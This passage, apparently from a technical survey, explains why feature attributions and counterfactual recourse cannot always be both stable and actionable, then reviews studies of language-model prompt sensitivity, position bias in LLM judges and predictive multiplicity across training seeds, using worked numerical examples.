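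When repeated runs give similar numbers but rank the features differently, the features probably have nearly equal attributions. Reporting each attribution with its range mostly solves this problem, because readers can then see that the order of two features is uncertain. For the applicant with a 94% probability of being a bad risk, the attribution for savings ranged from 0.028 to 0.065 and the attribution for credit amount from 0.018 to 0.088, so the five runs give no good basis for ranking one above the other.

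To find instability that comes from the boundary, an investigator must first remove sampling variation, by calculating the attributions exactly or averaging many runs, and then change the input slightly. If the attributions still change sharply, the features affect the model's output differently at the two inputs. More computation won't remove this instability, because it is a property of the model. A smoother model's attributions would change less, but a mathematical result about recourse limits how far any attribution can also guide a person towards a different decision.

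A small margin alone does not cause this instability. In a linear classifier, exact attributions for the margin stay almost the same as an applicant's margin moves from just above zero to just below it. The first applicant's eight numbers would be identical in every run, and four of them would each still have been enough to reverse the decision.

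## Why an attribution cannot always be both stable and a guide to changing the decision

A rejected loan applicant often wants to know what to change before applying again. Recourse is a change that a person could make to their own input to get a different decision. Ideally, the attribution that explains a rejection would also point towards recourse, and nearly identical applicants would get nearly identical attributions. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proved that no attribution method can guarantee both. For some models, every method either gives very different attributions to nearly identical people or fails to point towards recourse for someone who could have changed the decision.

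### The two requirements

The theorem treats an attribution as a direction. A positive number for savings tells the person to increase them, and a negative number for debt tells the person to reduce it. Let x be the person's features, δ the furthest they can move, and f the model's score, with a score of zero or more meaning acceptance. The accepted inputs within reach are

T(x) = { y : ‖y − x‖ ≤ δ and f(y) ≥ 0 }

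An attribution method φ is recourse sensitive if, whenever T(x) contains at least one point,

φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

In other words, if the person can get accepted, moving some distance in the direction of the attribution will achieve it. This requirement is lenient, because the attribution can be any size above zero and doesn't have to point along the shortest route. If no change within reach would help, it can point anywhere. That case can be common. In one test in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), 22.2% of rejected people had no available change that would alter the prediction, so any list of important features would have misled them.

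The second requirement is continuity, which Lamport also assumed in his argument about the donkey. It means that we can make φ(x′) as close as we like to φ(x) by choosing x′ close enough to x. The usual argument for continuity is that similar people should get similar options.

### The proof in one dimension

Suppose a model accepts values of −1 or less and values of 1 or more, and rejects everything in between. A person can change their value by at most 1.2.

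| Starting point | Values within reach | Ways to get accepted | What the attribution must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −1.5 to 0.9 | left only | negative |
| 0 | −1.2 to 1.2 | left or right | negative or positive, but not zero |
| 0.3 | −0.9 to 1.5 | right only | positive |

A continuous function can't go from a negative value to a positive one without passing through zero, so a continuous attribution must be zero somewhere between −0.3 and 0.3. A zero gives the person at that point no guidance, and recourse sensitivity rules it out because everyone in that range can get accepted by moving left or right. No attribution can therefore meet both requirements for this model.

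The contradiction depends on how far people can move. With a reach of 0.8, nobody between −0.2 and 0.2 could get accepted, so the attribution could pass through zero there and still guide everyone who could. With a reach of 2, every rejected person could get to 1, so the attribution could point right for all of them. That would be stable and would work, but a person at −0.9 would have to move 1.9 to the right when moving 0.1 to the left would have been enough. The two requirements conflict when the reach is at least 1 and less than 2. Fokkema and colleagues found the same range for a two-dimensional model that rejects everything inside a circle of radius 1.

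The theorem holds for every reach δ, though the model that exhibits the problem changes with δ. The proof constructs a continuous score that is low between −0.75δ and 0.75δ and high beyond 0.875δ on either side, and the same argument applies. For inputs with many features, the proof places this pattern along a straight line through the input space.

This shows that such models exist, but not how common they are. The argument requires only a region where some people must move in one direction to change the decision and their neighbours must move in the other, with an overlap where either direction works. One squared term in an otherwise linear model can create such a region. Fokkema and colleagues therefore expect the problem in most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks.

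### A tie between explanations

The person left without guidance is not at the decision boundary. If the score is x² − 1, someone at 0 scores −1, the lowest score the model can give, so their rejection is as clear as possible. They are midway between the two points where the decision would change, x = −1 and x = 1, so the explanations are tied even though the outcome is not close.

The reason for the rejection is stable too. At both −0.01 and 0.01, the value is too near the middle, and only the shortest route to acceptance differs. Near the boundary at 1, by contrast, the model rejects a person at 0.99 and accepts one at 1.01, but everyone just below 1 gets the same advice, to increase the value slightly. Unstable advice is therefore not evidence that a decision was nearly tied or lacked a determinate reason.

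Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with an automatic check on profile photos. The check squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and accepts the photo if the difference is at least about 77 in pixel value. If the two are equally bright, either a darker or a lighter background could fix the photo. For one such photo, the gradient methods gave every pixel an attribution of zero, SHAP a tiny negative value, and one version of LIME a large positive value. None of these attributions helped fix the photo, because lightening or darkening all of it evenly doesn't change the contrast.

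SmoothGrad, one of the gradient methods, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. It is always continuous, so by the theorem it must sometimes fail to provide recourse. For a score of x² − 1, its attribution is 2x, whose sign gives the right direction to change x everywhere except at exactly 0. Few people will be at exactly 0, but the attribution can also mislead people near 0. At 0.001 the attribution is only 0.002, so a person who takes its size as a measure of importance would conclude that the feature hardly matters.

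The theorem is not an objection to attributions that nobody uses as directions for changing the decision. For example, the loan classifier's score is 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 1, so an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores −0.5. If the background applicants average an income of 40 and the same debt, SHAP gives income −0.5 and debt 0. This is correct, because the applicant's below-average income counted against them. But using the negative value as a direction would mean earning less, which would lower the score. So even for a linear model, a correct attribution can be a bad guide to changing the decision.

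A correct explanation in words may also fail to show how to change a decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines language models' explanations of denied requests under seven systems of rules. In six of them, when a denial had two or more reasons, correcting only one of them almost never led to approval. Such denials are common, making up 2,176 of the 3,108 denials under the rules for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme.

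### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "we would have approved the loan if your savings had been 5,000 higher". The standard version looks for the smallest such change. If c(x) is the closest accepted input, the corresponding attribution is

φ(x) = c(x) − x

This is always recourse sensitive, so by the theorem it must sometimes jump. In the one-dimensional example, its advice is to move 0.99 to the left for a person at −0.01 and 0.99 to the right for a person at 0.01. At 0 both routes are equally short, so the program has to select one, perhaps the first it finds. The advice can therefore depend on a tie-breaker even when the decision itself was clear.

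Inputs with two equally close counterfactuals are rare, in the sense that they take up no volume in the space of inputs. But Fokkema and colleagues point out that every user near such an input has a close neighbour who gets very different advice, and in extreme cases this could be true of every user.

Which counterfactual is closest also depends on how the provider measures distance, for example on how much extra income counts as equal to a year in the same job. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that these measures are often contentious and that several counterfactuals can be true at once. It treats recourse as a kind of recommendation, not as an explanation that gives reasons. A counterfactual that changes only an improper feature, such as an applicant's ethnicity, is useless as a recommendation but evidence that something may be wrong with the decision.

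Near a boundary, the advice doesn't change abruptly, but the recommended change is tiny, and a small change in the model can make it insufficient or unnecessary. If the boundary is at 1, a person at 0.95 needs to move only 0.05. If the lender retrains the model and the boundary moves to 1.02, a person who followed the advice exactly gets rejected again. The same would happen to a person who started at 0.5, because the smallest sufficient change always ends at the boundary. But the shift adds 40% to the change the first person needs and only 4% to the second person's. If the boundary had moved to 0.94 instead, the first person would not have needed to change anything.

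Decision boundaries do move in practice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which retraining invalidated earlier advice, sometimes even with the same data. The paper adds that people following the advice can also make it invalid. Suppose an employer's model favours applicants who are active on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and rejected applicants are advised to be more active. If some use tools that generate activity automatically, activity stops predicting skill, and the retrained model gives it no weight. The paper recommends advising only changes that cause the outcome the model predicts, such as taking a relevant degree.

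Advice to make the smallest sufficient change also turns clear rejections into close approvals. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) summarises an earlier finding that people then move into regions where the correct class is more uncertain, so the model makes more mistakes. The earlier paper, *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2024), concludes that recourse is not reliably beneficial.

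### Ways out and what they cost

The simplest response is to accept the jumps. Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first when the two requirements conflict. A jump isn't always a fault. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) discusses the rule that similar people should get the same decision, and notes justified exceptions, such as loan applicants aged 17 and 18. Opposite advice to people at −0.01 and 0.01 has a justification too, since their shortest routes lead in opposite directions. The drawback is that neither person learns about the other route, which is almost as short.

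A person can be given several explanations instead of one. Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, consider returning every counterfactual that is at most some tolerance farther away than the closest one. With a tolerance of 0.2, a person at 0.05 hears about both the counterfactual at 1, which is 0.95 away, and the one at −1, which is 1.05 away. Leofante and Potyka prove that a person's closest counterfactual is also returned for anyone who gets the same decision and is less than half the tolerance away from that person.

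Some of the jump remains. A person at 0.09 learns of both routes, and a person at 0.11 only of the one to the right. This change is milder than a reversal because the better route stays on the list. The full list is also infinite when features vary continuously, since it includes every accepted point slightly beyond the boundary. Leofante and Potyka therefore select a few counterfactuals in different directions, at most five in their tests. After a small change to the input, their lists moved on average about half as far as those of DiCE, a widely used method, on a diabetes dataset, and about a third as far on a dataset of news articles. But the person still has to choose from the list, and *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) found that variety alone doesn't guarantee that any option is plausible.

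Another solution is to restrict the model. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the closest counterfactual is both continuous and recourse sensitive if the accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted inputs never leaves it. Each person then has only one closest accepted point, and two people's closest points are never further apart than their original inputs. Linear classifiers qualify, as does a model that accepts only values of 1 or more, but the lender has to give up most flexible models. The accepted region is the one that must be convex, so a model that accepts everything inside a circle qualifies, but one that accepts everything outside it doesn't.

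It may also be possible to keep the model and describe the change in different terms. For the circle, Fokkema and colleagues suggest telling a person at the centre to increase their distance from it in whatever way they can. For the photo check, the equivalent is "increase the contrast between yourself and the background". This advice applies to every rejected photo and doesn't change abruptly at the midpoint, because it lets the user choose between lighter and darker. The approach works only if someone can find a description that is both simple and understandable, which is much harder for a neural network with hundreds of features.

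None of these remedies protects advice against a moving boundary, but the provider can do so by recommending a larger change than the current boundary requires. Suppose the boundary after retraining is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 1.1. A person would then have to reach 1.09 for a 90% chance of acceptance. This nearly triples the required change for someone at 0.95, from 0.05 to 0.14, but increases it by only 18% for someone at 0.5.

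Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, studied this kind of advice on 39 datasets. They found that it demands more of people and pushes them towards the behaviour of the majority, which disadvantages underrepresented groups. They argue that the system's owner should share the burden by choosing, from equally good replacement models, one that still accepts people who followed earlier advice. Sometimes no advice is safe enough, because, as Jabbari (2026) points out in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, the regions accepted by different models may not overlap, or may overlap only beyond what a person can manage. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) proves a separate impossibility for advice that relies on one change causing another. If taking a course would lead to acceptance only by raising the applicant's income, and it's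 unclear whether the course would do so, there may be no action that works under both possibilities.

The provider can also state how far the advice extends. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that a counterfactual gives no information about the model's behaviour, in their formal sense, unless it holds throughout some region around the recommended point or around the person. A counterfactual exactly on the boundary usually fails both conditions, because some points right next to it are rejections. They propose adding a card to the explanation. One example advises a loan applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks, and adds that the advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, though a change of job might invalidate it. Producing the card requires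 extra analysis of the model, and the region may be so small that the applicant is unlikely to stay within it.

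## Whether the internal weighing stays the same when the answer flips

An attribution describes how a model weighed a single input. When an irrelevant change flips the decision, an investigator can compare the attributions from before and after. If the model has a stable weighing with a thin margin, nearly all the contributions should stay the same, as they did for the loan applicant with +4.1 for approval and −4.0 against. If the wording constructs the preference, the contributions should change.

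Suppose a model switches from Wilson to Harris when someone changes "Answer:" to "ANSWER:" in the prompt. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Contribution to Wilson's lead | Original prompt | New prompt, stable weighing | New prompt, rearranged weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering licence | +1.2 | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| Experience | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| Communication | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
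| Prompt format | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Margin | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The answer can flip in the same way whether or not the internal weighing changes. If the weighing is stable, the licence favours Wilson under both prompts, so it can be a determinate reason for choosing him. If the weighing changes, the licence counts for him under one prompt and against him under the other, so it can't be a determinate reason for choosing him.

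### Splitting a score into interactions

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues ran a version of this test on 50 open language models. They studied the log-odds of the correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the same as its margin when only two answers have any probability. They replaced words in the input with a placeholder and recorded the score for every combination of hidden and visible words. An interaction is the extra effect that a set of words S has when all of them are visible:

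I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, and v(T) is the score when only the words in T are visible. Their example is the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" is an idiom for a beginner. Suppose a model gives these scores to the reading "beginner":

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | −2.0 |
| "green" | −1.8 |
| "hand" | −1.5 |
| both | 1.0 |

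"Green" alone adds 0.2 and "hand" alone adds 0.5. Their interaction is 1.0 − (−1.8) − (−1.5) + (−2.0) = 2.3, so most of the effect comes from the idiom rather than from either word alone. The starting score and the three effects add up to the full score: −2.0 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 2.3 = 1.0.

Under this formula, the stable-weighing account predicts that a prompt format which only adds a fixed bonus will leave every interaction exactly the same. For example, if a new format raises all four scores by 0.3, the starting score becomes −1.7, but the three effects remain 0.2, 0.5 and 2.3.

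### What happened to the interactions

Qin and colleagues put multiple-choice questions into five templates that differed only in capitals and punctuation, such as "Answers:" and "ANSWERS::", or "A." and "A)". They treated the words of the question and options as the input and the template as background, then compared the salient interactions (the few with large effects).

In one question, the model had to pick the animal that does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" switched its choice from the correct answer, dogs, to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which should favour the correct answer, fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

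Such changes were typical when the answer flipped:

| Change in a salient interaction | Share when the answer flipped |
|---|---|
| Reversed sign | about 50% |
| Kept its sign but more than doubled or less than halved | 42.6% to 47.4% |
| Stayed similar | 2.7% to 6.8% |

Most salient interactions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same. In the individual cases that Qin and colleagues examined, 60% to 80% of these interactions were unstable.

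They also scored each model from 0 to 2 on how much its interactions changed. A reversed sign counts as 2 and a doubling as 0.67. The most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27, equivalent to every interaction changing by a factor of about 4.5. Larger models generally scored lower than smaller ones in the same series, and adding a worked example to the prompt also lowered scores. Interactions between a few words were more stable than those between many.

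### What the interactions can show

These results count against the simplest stable-weighing account, in which a new format adds only a fixed bonus. They are weaker evidence that the model's considerations switched from favoring one answer to favoring the other, partly because an interaction between k words combines 2^k scores, so small changes in the scores can add up. If a new format shifts each score by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, an interaction between four words typically shifts by 0.4, and one between ten words by 3.2. This could partly explain why interactions between many words are less stable.

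Most of the scores also come from damaged text. The question about eggs has 13 words, counting the options, which gives 8,192 combinations of hidden and visible words. Only one combination leaves the question intact. In the others, a token for unknown words or padding, depending on the model, fills the gaps. A model might respond erratically to such text even if it handles the intact question consistently.

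Different decompositions can also fit the same scores. Besides the interactions described above, Qin and colleagues use "or" interactions, which take effect when at least one word in a set is visible. Suppose a review gets a score of 1 for being negative if "terrible", "awful" or both are visible, and 0 otherwise. A single "or" interaction of 1 fits these scores. So do separate effects of 1 for each word and an interaction of −1 between them. With both kinds, there are twice as many interactions as scores, so the researchers select the decomposition with the smallest total effect. Two prompts with similar scores could get different decompositions.

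Weak interactions are probably not the main source of the instability. When the researchers quadrupled the threshold for counting an interaction as salient, the overall score of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell only from 1.33 to 1.22, and some other models' scores rose. But they grouped the results by whether the answer changed, not by its margin, so the results don't show whether interactions change more in close decisions than in clear ones. The main tests used only open models on multiple-choice questions, though further tests on open-ended tasks gave similar patterns.

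A word's total effect is more relevant to whether it provides a reason. Hiding "green" in the example lowers the score by 2.5, from 1.0 to −1.5. This drop combines the word's own effect, 0.2, with its interaction with "hand", 2.3. The two parts could change without changing the total. An investigator can therefore delete Wilson's licence under both prompt formats and compare how far his lead falls. If his lead falls by about the same amount each time, the licence is a stable consideration, even if its interactions with other words have changed.

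### How large a shift causes a flip

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, study the model's internal state, the list of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Suppose two prompts with the same meaning produce states h₀ and h₁, and g is the gradient of an answer's log-probability at h₀. To first order, which means treating the model as linear near h₀, the change in log-probability is g · (h₁ − h₀). Its size can't exceed the size of the gradient times the distance between the states:

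|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

A flip depends on two options, so the relevant quantity is their margin. Let m be Wilson's lead over Harris under the first prompt and G the gradient of that lead. Subtracting the formula for Harris from the formula for Wilson gives

new margin ≈ m + G · (h₁ − h₀)

The choice flips if the second term is negative and larger than m in size. To first order, a flip is impossible if ‖G‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖ is less than m. For example, if the gradient has a size of 0.05 and the states are 4 apart, the margin can shift by at most 0.2. The bound expresses the stable-weighing account mathematically, because it treats the gradient as a set of fixed weights and lets only the state change.

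*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports a case in which reordering the options flipped a model's answer. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off. It chose option A in all four orders tested, so it was right only when "heat" was option A. When "heat" moved to B and "electrical" took its place, the model gave "electrical" 56% of the probability and "heat" 44%, a log-odds margin of 0.24 against "heat". The reordering therefore shifted the margin by the original lead of "heat" over "electrical" plus 0.24.

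The bound gives the largest possible shift in the margin. The actual shift depends on the angle between the gradient and the movement of the state, and is often much smaller. In a space with 3,000 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a movement in a random direction would typically shift the margin by only about 2% of the maximum.

### Whether the network amplifies the change

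Liu and Chu measured the bound layer by layer in small open models, using 12 templates. In a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the distance between the states rose from nearly zero to about 70. The gradient shrank, but not by enough to stop the bound from rising. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same class mostly moved closer together until the last stage. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread apart prompts with the same meaning, which makes it hard to keep their answers consistent. Sensitivity fell when they forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, which is evidence that the distance contributes to sensitivity.

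The growth in distance doesn't show that the answer is becoming more sensitive. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every state to length 1, so two states can be at most 2 apart. A distance of 70 shows that they didn't do this for the language model. States usually get longer in later layers, so the distance can grow even if the angle between the states stays the same. The change in an answer's log-probability is the same whichever layer an investigator calculates it from, so a bound that rises through the layers is getting looser.

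Liu and Chu acknowledge that a linear approximation may also be poor at such distances. If the gradient at h₁ differs greatly from the gradient at h₀, the internal weighing has changed too. We therefore can't use the bound to decide between the two accounts.

They also found that in nearly every model, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. The template may not have had more influence on the choice, though, because a template that raises the scores of all the options equally would explain much of the variation in raw scores without affecting any margin between options.

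Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, compared flipped and stable answers more directly. They changed names or number formats in 677 maths problems, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars", and gave both versions to three small open models. They estimated what each layer would predict if it were the last. The predictions for the two versions stayed similar throughout when the answer remained correct, but moved apart when a correct answer became wrong. In Mistral 7B, the difference between versions was about 1.7 times as large for flipped answers as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the final layer. Some of this growth is inevitable, because different answers require different final predictions, but the gap at layer 4 shows that the predictions began to separate early.

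Han and colleagues then tried to undo 60 flips in each model. One layer at a time, they copied the internal state from the original problem into the reworded one at the words that differed. This restored the correct answer in 43 cases for Llama 3 8B, three for Mistral 7B and none for Qwen2.5 7B. Changing a single layer was therefore enough to reverse many of Llama's flips, but the effect in the other two models was too widely distributed for this repair. These results don't settle whether each consideration kept the same weight in the decision, but they suggest that an explanation of flips in one model may not apply to another.

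### Locating a preference for a position

Researchers have had more success locating the effect of one tie-breaker, an option's position. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 41 open models that judged which of two answers was better. They switched off attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Switching off the heads that contributed most to position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others, so these heads were not specific to one set of questions.

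They selected the heads by testing the effect of removing them. A common attribution method, which credits each component with what it adds directly to the final score, predicted these effects poorly (correlation 0.31). The method misses indirect effects, and about 82% of the biased effect passed through other components first.

Another approach is to look for a direction in the internal state. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for five reward models, which score answers and help developers to train language models. They averaged the states of examples with a feature and subtracted the average for examples without it. Scaling the result to a length of one gives a direction p, which they removed from every state h:

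new h = h − (p · h) p

Suppose p · h is 1 when Wilson comes first and −1 when Harris does, and each unit of p · h adds 0.2 to Wilson's lead. If Wilson is better by 0.1 on the merits, he leads by 0.3 when he comes first and trails by 0.1 when he comes second. Removing the direction leaves him ahead by 0.1 in both orders.

This method reduced the effect of position in three of the five reward models, while average accuracy on a general benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the method could not remove the models' tendency to agree with a user's wrong answers without reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

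A direction linked to position can also affect content. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had models write multiple-choice questions. A model's internal state before it wrote the options partly predicted where the correct answer would go. Adding a position direction to that state moved the correct answer from A to B in up to 22% of cases, compared with 8% to 10% for random directions of the same size. But adding the direction sometimes changed the question too. In one case, a question about the world's largest desert became one about the largest continent. Removing a position direction from a hiring model could likewise change how it scores the candidates' merits.

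Other influences may need separate treatment. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) found that the directions for two irrelevant cues in physics problems were nearly perpendicular, so removing one would leave the other almost unchanged. Researchers can also misidentify where an influence is located. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), switching off heads that scored highly for social bias did not reduce unfairness more than switching off random heads from the same layers.

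### What locating the tie-breaker explains

Suppose an engineer finds the attention heads behind a hiring model's preference for the first-listed candidate and switches them off. If this stops the flips, the engineer has good evidence of what caused them, but not of whether there was a reason to choose Wilson over Harris. That depends on the lead that remains and what it is based on, as it does when an investigator balances out the order of the candidates. Switching off heads removed only about a third to a half of the bias in Mukherjee and Sitaram's tests, so the engineer also has to check that the remaining lead isn't an effect of position.

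Judge models' internal states can contain information about answer quality that their verdicts don't reflect, though that information may not be the models' true preference. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judge models on a benchmark whose worse answers look better on the surface. The verdicts agreed with people only 45.6% of the time, even after the researchers averaged out the order of the answers. A small classifier trained on the models' internal states matched people's judgments 84.6% of the time, and still 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features.

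But the classifier had learned from human judgements which parts of the state to use, and the judge may not have used them in the same way. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore distinguish information that a researcher can read in a state, information that can change the verdict, and information that the judge used. They establish the first two but not the third. Similarly, the classifier that Shaik and colleagues trained to predict flips worked on a second benchmark without retraining, but this doesn't show that the judges used the information it detected. So an employer can't justify choosing Wilson by showing that a classifier can detect his licence in the model's internal state.

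## Decisions that another training run would have reversed

The tests so far keep the model fixed and change its input, its internal state or the conditions of the run. But the model itself usually depends on a random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Training again with a new seed produces a different model, which can be just as accurate and still decide the same person's case differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) separates the choices that developers make deliberately or by convention from arbitrary ones, such as the random seed.

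Equally accurate models can disagree about many decisions. If two loan models each get 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, they may make the same 100 mistakes and never disagree, or make entirely different mistakes and disagree about 200 applicants. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that models can disagree even after training on the same data. This happens when training is random and can reach different solutions, as with neural networks. Logistic regression normally has one best fit to a dataset, so changing the random seed doesn't change the result.

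### Self-consistency

To measure how far a decision depends on the training run, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use self-consistency, the chance that two models from the same training process agree on a case. If a share p of the models accept an applicant, then

self-consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose 70% of retrained models accept. Two models drawn at random both accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both refuse 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time. This is close to the minimum of 50%, which occurs when retrained models split evenly.

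| Share of models that accept | Self-consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 82% | 70% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% |

Cooper and colleagues trained 100 logistic regression models on COMPAS, a US dataset for predicting reoffending, drawing a new random sample of the training data each time. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split evenly on another. When the researchers used 101 random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half of the people had a self-consistency (the probability that two of the models agree about a person) below 70%, and nearly a quarter were close to 50%. However, a new sample leaves out some of the data and repeats some of the rest, so it changes more than a new random seed does.

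Self-consistency describes the training process, not any single model. It also says nothing about accuracy, because all the models can make the same mistake.

### Diagnostic images

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the seed in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They took networks already trained to classify ordinary photographs, gave the last layer new random weights and trained the whole network on medical images. They trained 1,000 models, 50 for each combination of five types of image and four network designs. The 50 models in each combination differed only in the starting weights of the last layer.

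The share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. Lockfisch and colleagues describe the predictions on these images as "ultimately determined by a random seed".

That description fits some images better than others. An image counts as unstable even if 49 models agree and one doesn't, and in that case two random models still agree 96% of the time, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that half the diagnoses were coin tosses. The ultrasound models were also trained on only 546 images and tested on 156, while the blood-cell models were trained on 11,959 and tested on 3,421.

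The models also may not have been equally good. The researchers mainly checked whether confidence intervals for accuracy overlapped, and by this lenient criterion, all but two of the 1,000 models were indistinguishable from the best of their group. A stricter test compared models image by image. For one design on abdominal scans, it distinguished 88% of the alternatives from the best model on the test images. Some disagreements were therefore between better and worse models. A developer would still have struggled to choose between them, because accuracy on the validation images, which developers use to select a model, was a poor guide to accuracy on the test images.

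More accurate models disagreed less often. On the breast ultrasounds, a larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. When a larger network was no more accurate, this share hardly changed.

### Recidivism scores

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much less disagreement among similarly accurate models than was theoretically possible. They studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess inmates' risk of reoffending. They built 78 alternative scoring models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models drawn at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people.

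Singh and Castillo find the worst case by counting the pairs of models that disagree. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs disagree about that person. Agreement is lowest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over the people. Suppose ten models are each wrong about 30% of people. If exactly three models are wrong about each person, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree about each person, and average self-consistency is 53%. If all ten models are wrong about the same 30% of people, average self-consistency is 100%.

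If 78 models are each wrong about 35% of people, the lowest possible average agreement between pairs of models is about 54%. The scoring models from which Singh and Castillo began their search had roughly that error rate. The observed average agreement, 91%, is far higher because the models' mistakes largely overlapped.

The choice of models may also explain part of the agreement. Singh and Castillo required similar error rates across demographic groups, and they didn't allow an unfavourable fact about an inmate to lower the risk score. Both conditions exclude models that might have disagreed. All 78 models also learned from the same data, whereas Cooper and colleagues drew a new sample for each model. The 91% therefore describes only the models this procedure produced, and some other acceptable model might still reverse a given person's prediction.

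The models reached similar predictions with very different weights, so even a unanimous prediction can be based on different considerations in different models. Ganesh and colleagues cite several studies in which equally good models gave conflicting feature attributions. SHAP attributions also vary between runs on a single model.

### Whether the affected cases are close calls

Many of the affected cases are close calls. In the recidivism study, the 78 models disagreed mainly about people whose average score across the models was close to the cutoff. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites an earlier finding that predictions near decision boundaries vary most from model to model. But someone who has only the deployed model can't calculate the average, and that model's own margin can make a close case look clear or a clear case look close.

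Suppose a loan applicant's margin is normally distributed across retrained models, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. About 69% of the models approve the loan, so self-consistency is 57%. The lender may deploy a model that gives a margin of 3 and approves with 95% confidence. Another applicant's margins have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so practically every model approves the loan, but with only about 52% confidence. Only the first applicant's approval depends on the training seed, even though the deployed model is more confident in it.

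Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, found that a model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether another training run would reverse its decision. They trained language models further on small sets of records, such as credit applications written out as sentences, using 40 seeds for each task. Depending on the task and the number of training examples, between 6% and 29% of cases got conflicting predictions from at least two models. When the researchers plotted the decision boundaries of such models on simple artificial data, they found irregular patches of the opposite decision, even where a model should have been confident, and the location of these patches varied with the seed.

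They therefore also looked at the model's predictions for slightly altered versions of the input's numerical representation. Their measure, local stability, is the model's average confidence at these nearby points minus the average difference between those confidences and its confidence at the input. If a model is 95% confident about an applicant and gives 95%, 95%, 95% and 35% at four nearby points, the average is 80% and the average difference is 15 points, so local stability is 0.65. A model that gives 80% at all five points scores 0.80, even though it is less confident about the applicant.

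The table shows how strongly each measure, taken from one model, correlated with how often pairs of models disagreed. The models were trained on 128 examples, and the correlations are absolute values.

| Dataset | Confidence | Local stability |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Income | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| German credit | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Bank marketing | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Heart disease | 0.46 | 0.90 |
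| Car evaluation | 0.26 | 0.91 |

On a larger dataset of hospital readmissions, 20% of predictions had at least 75% confidence but local stability below 0.75. Hamman and colleagues trained only one model on that dataset, so they didn't check whether another seed would have reversed those predictions.

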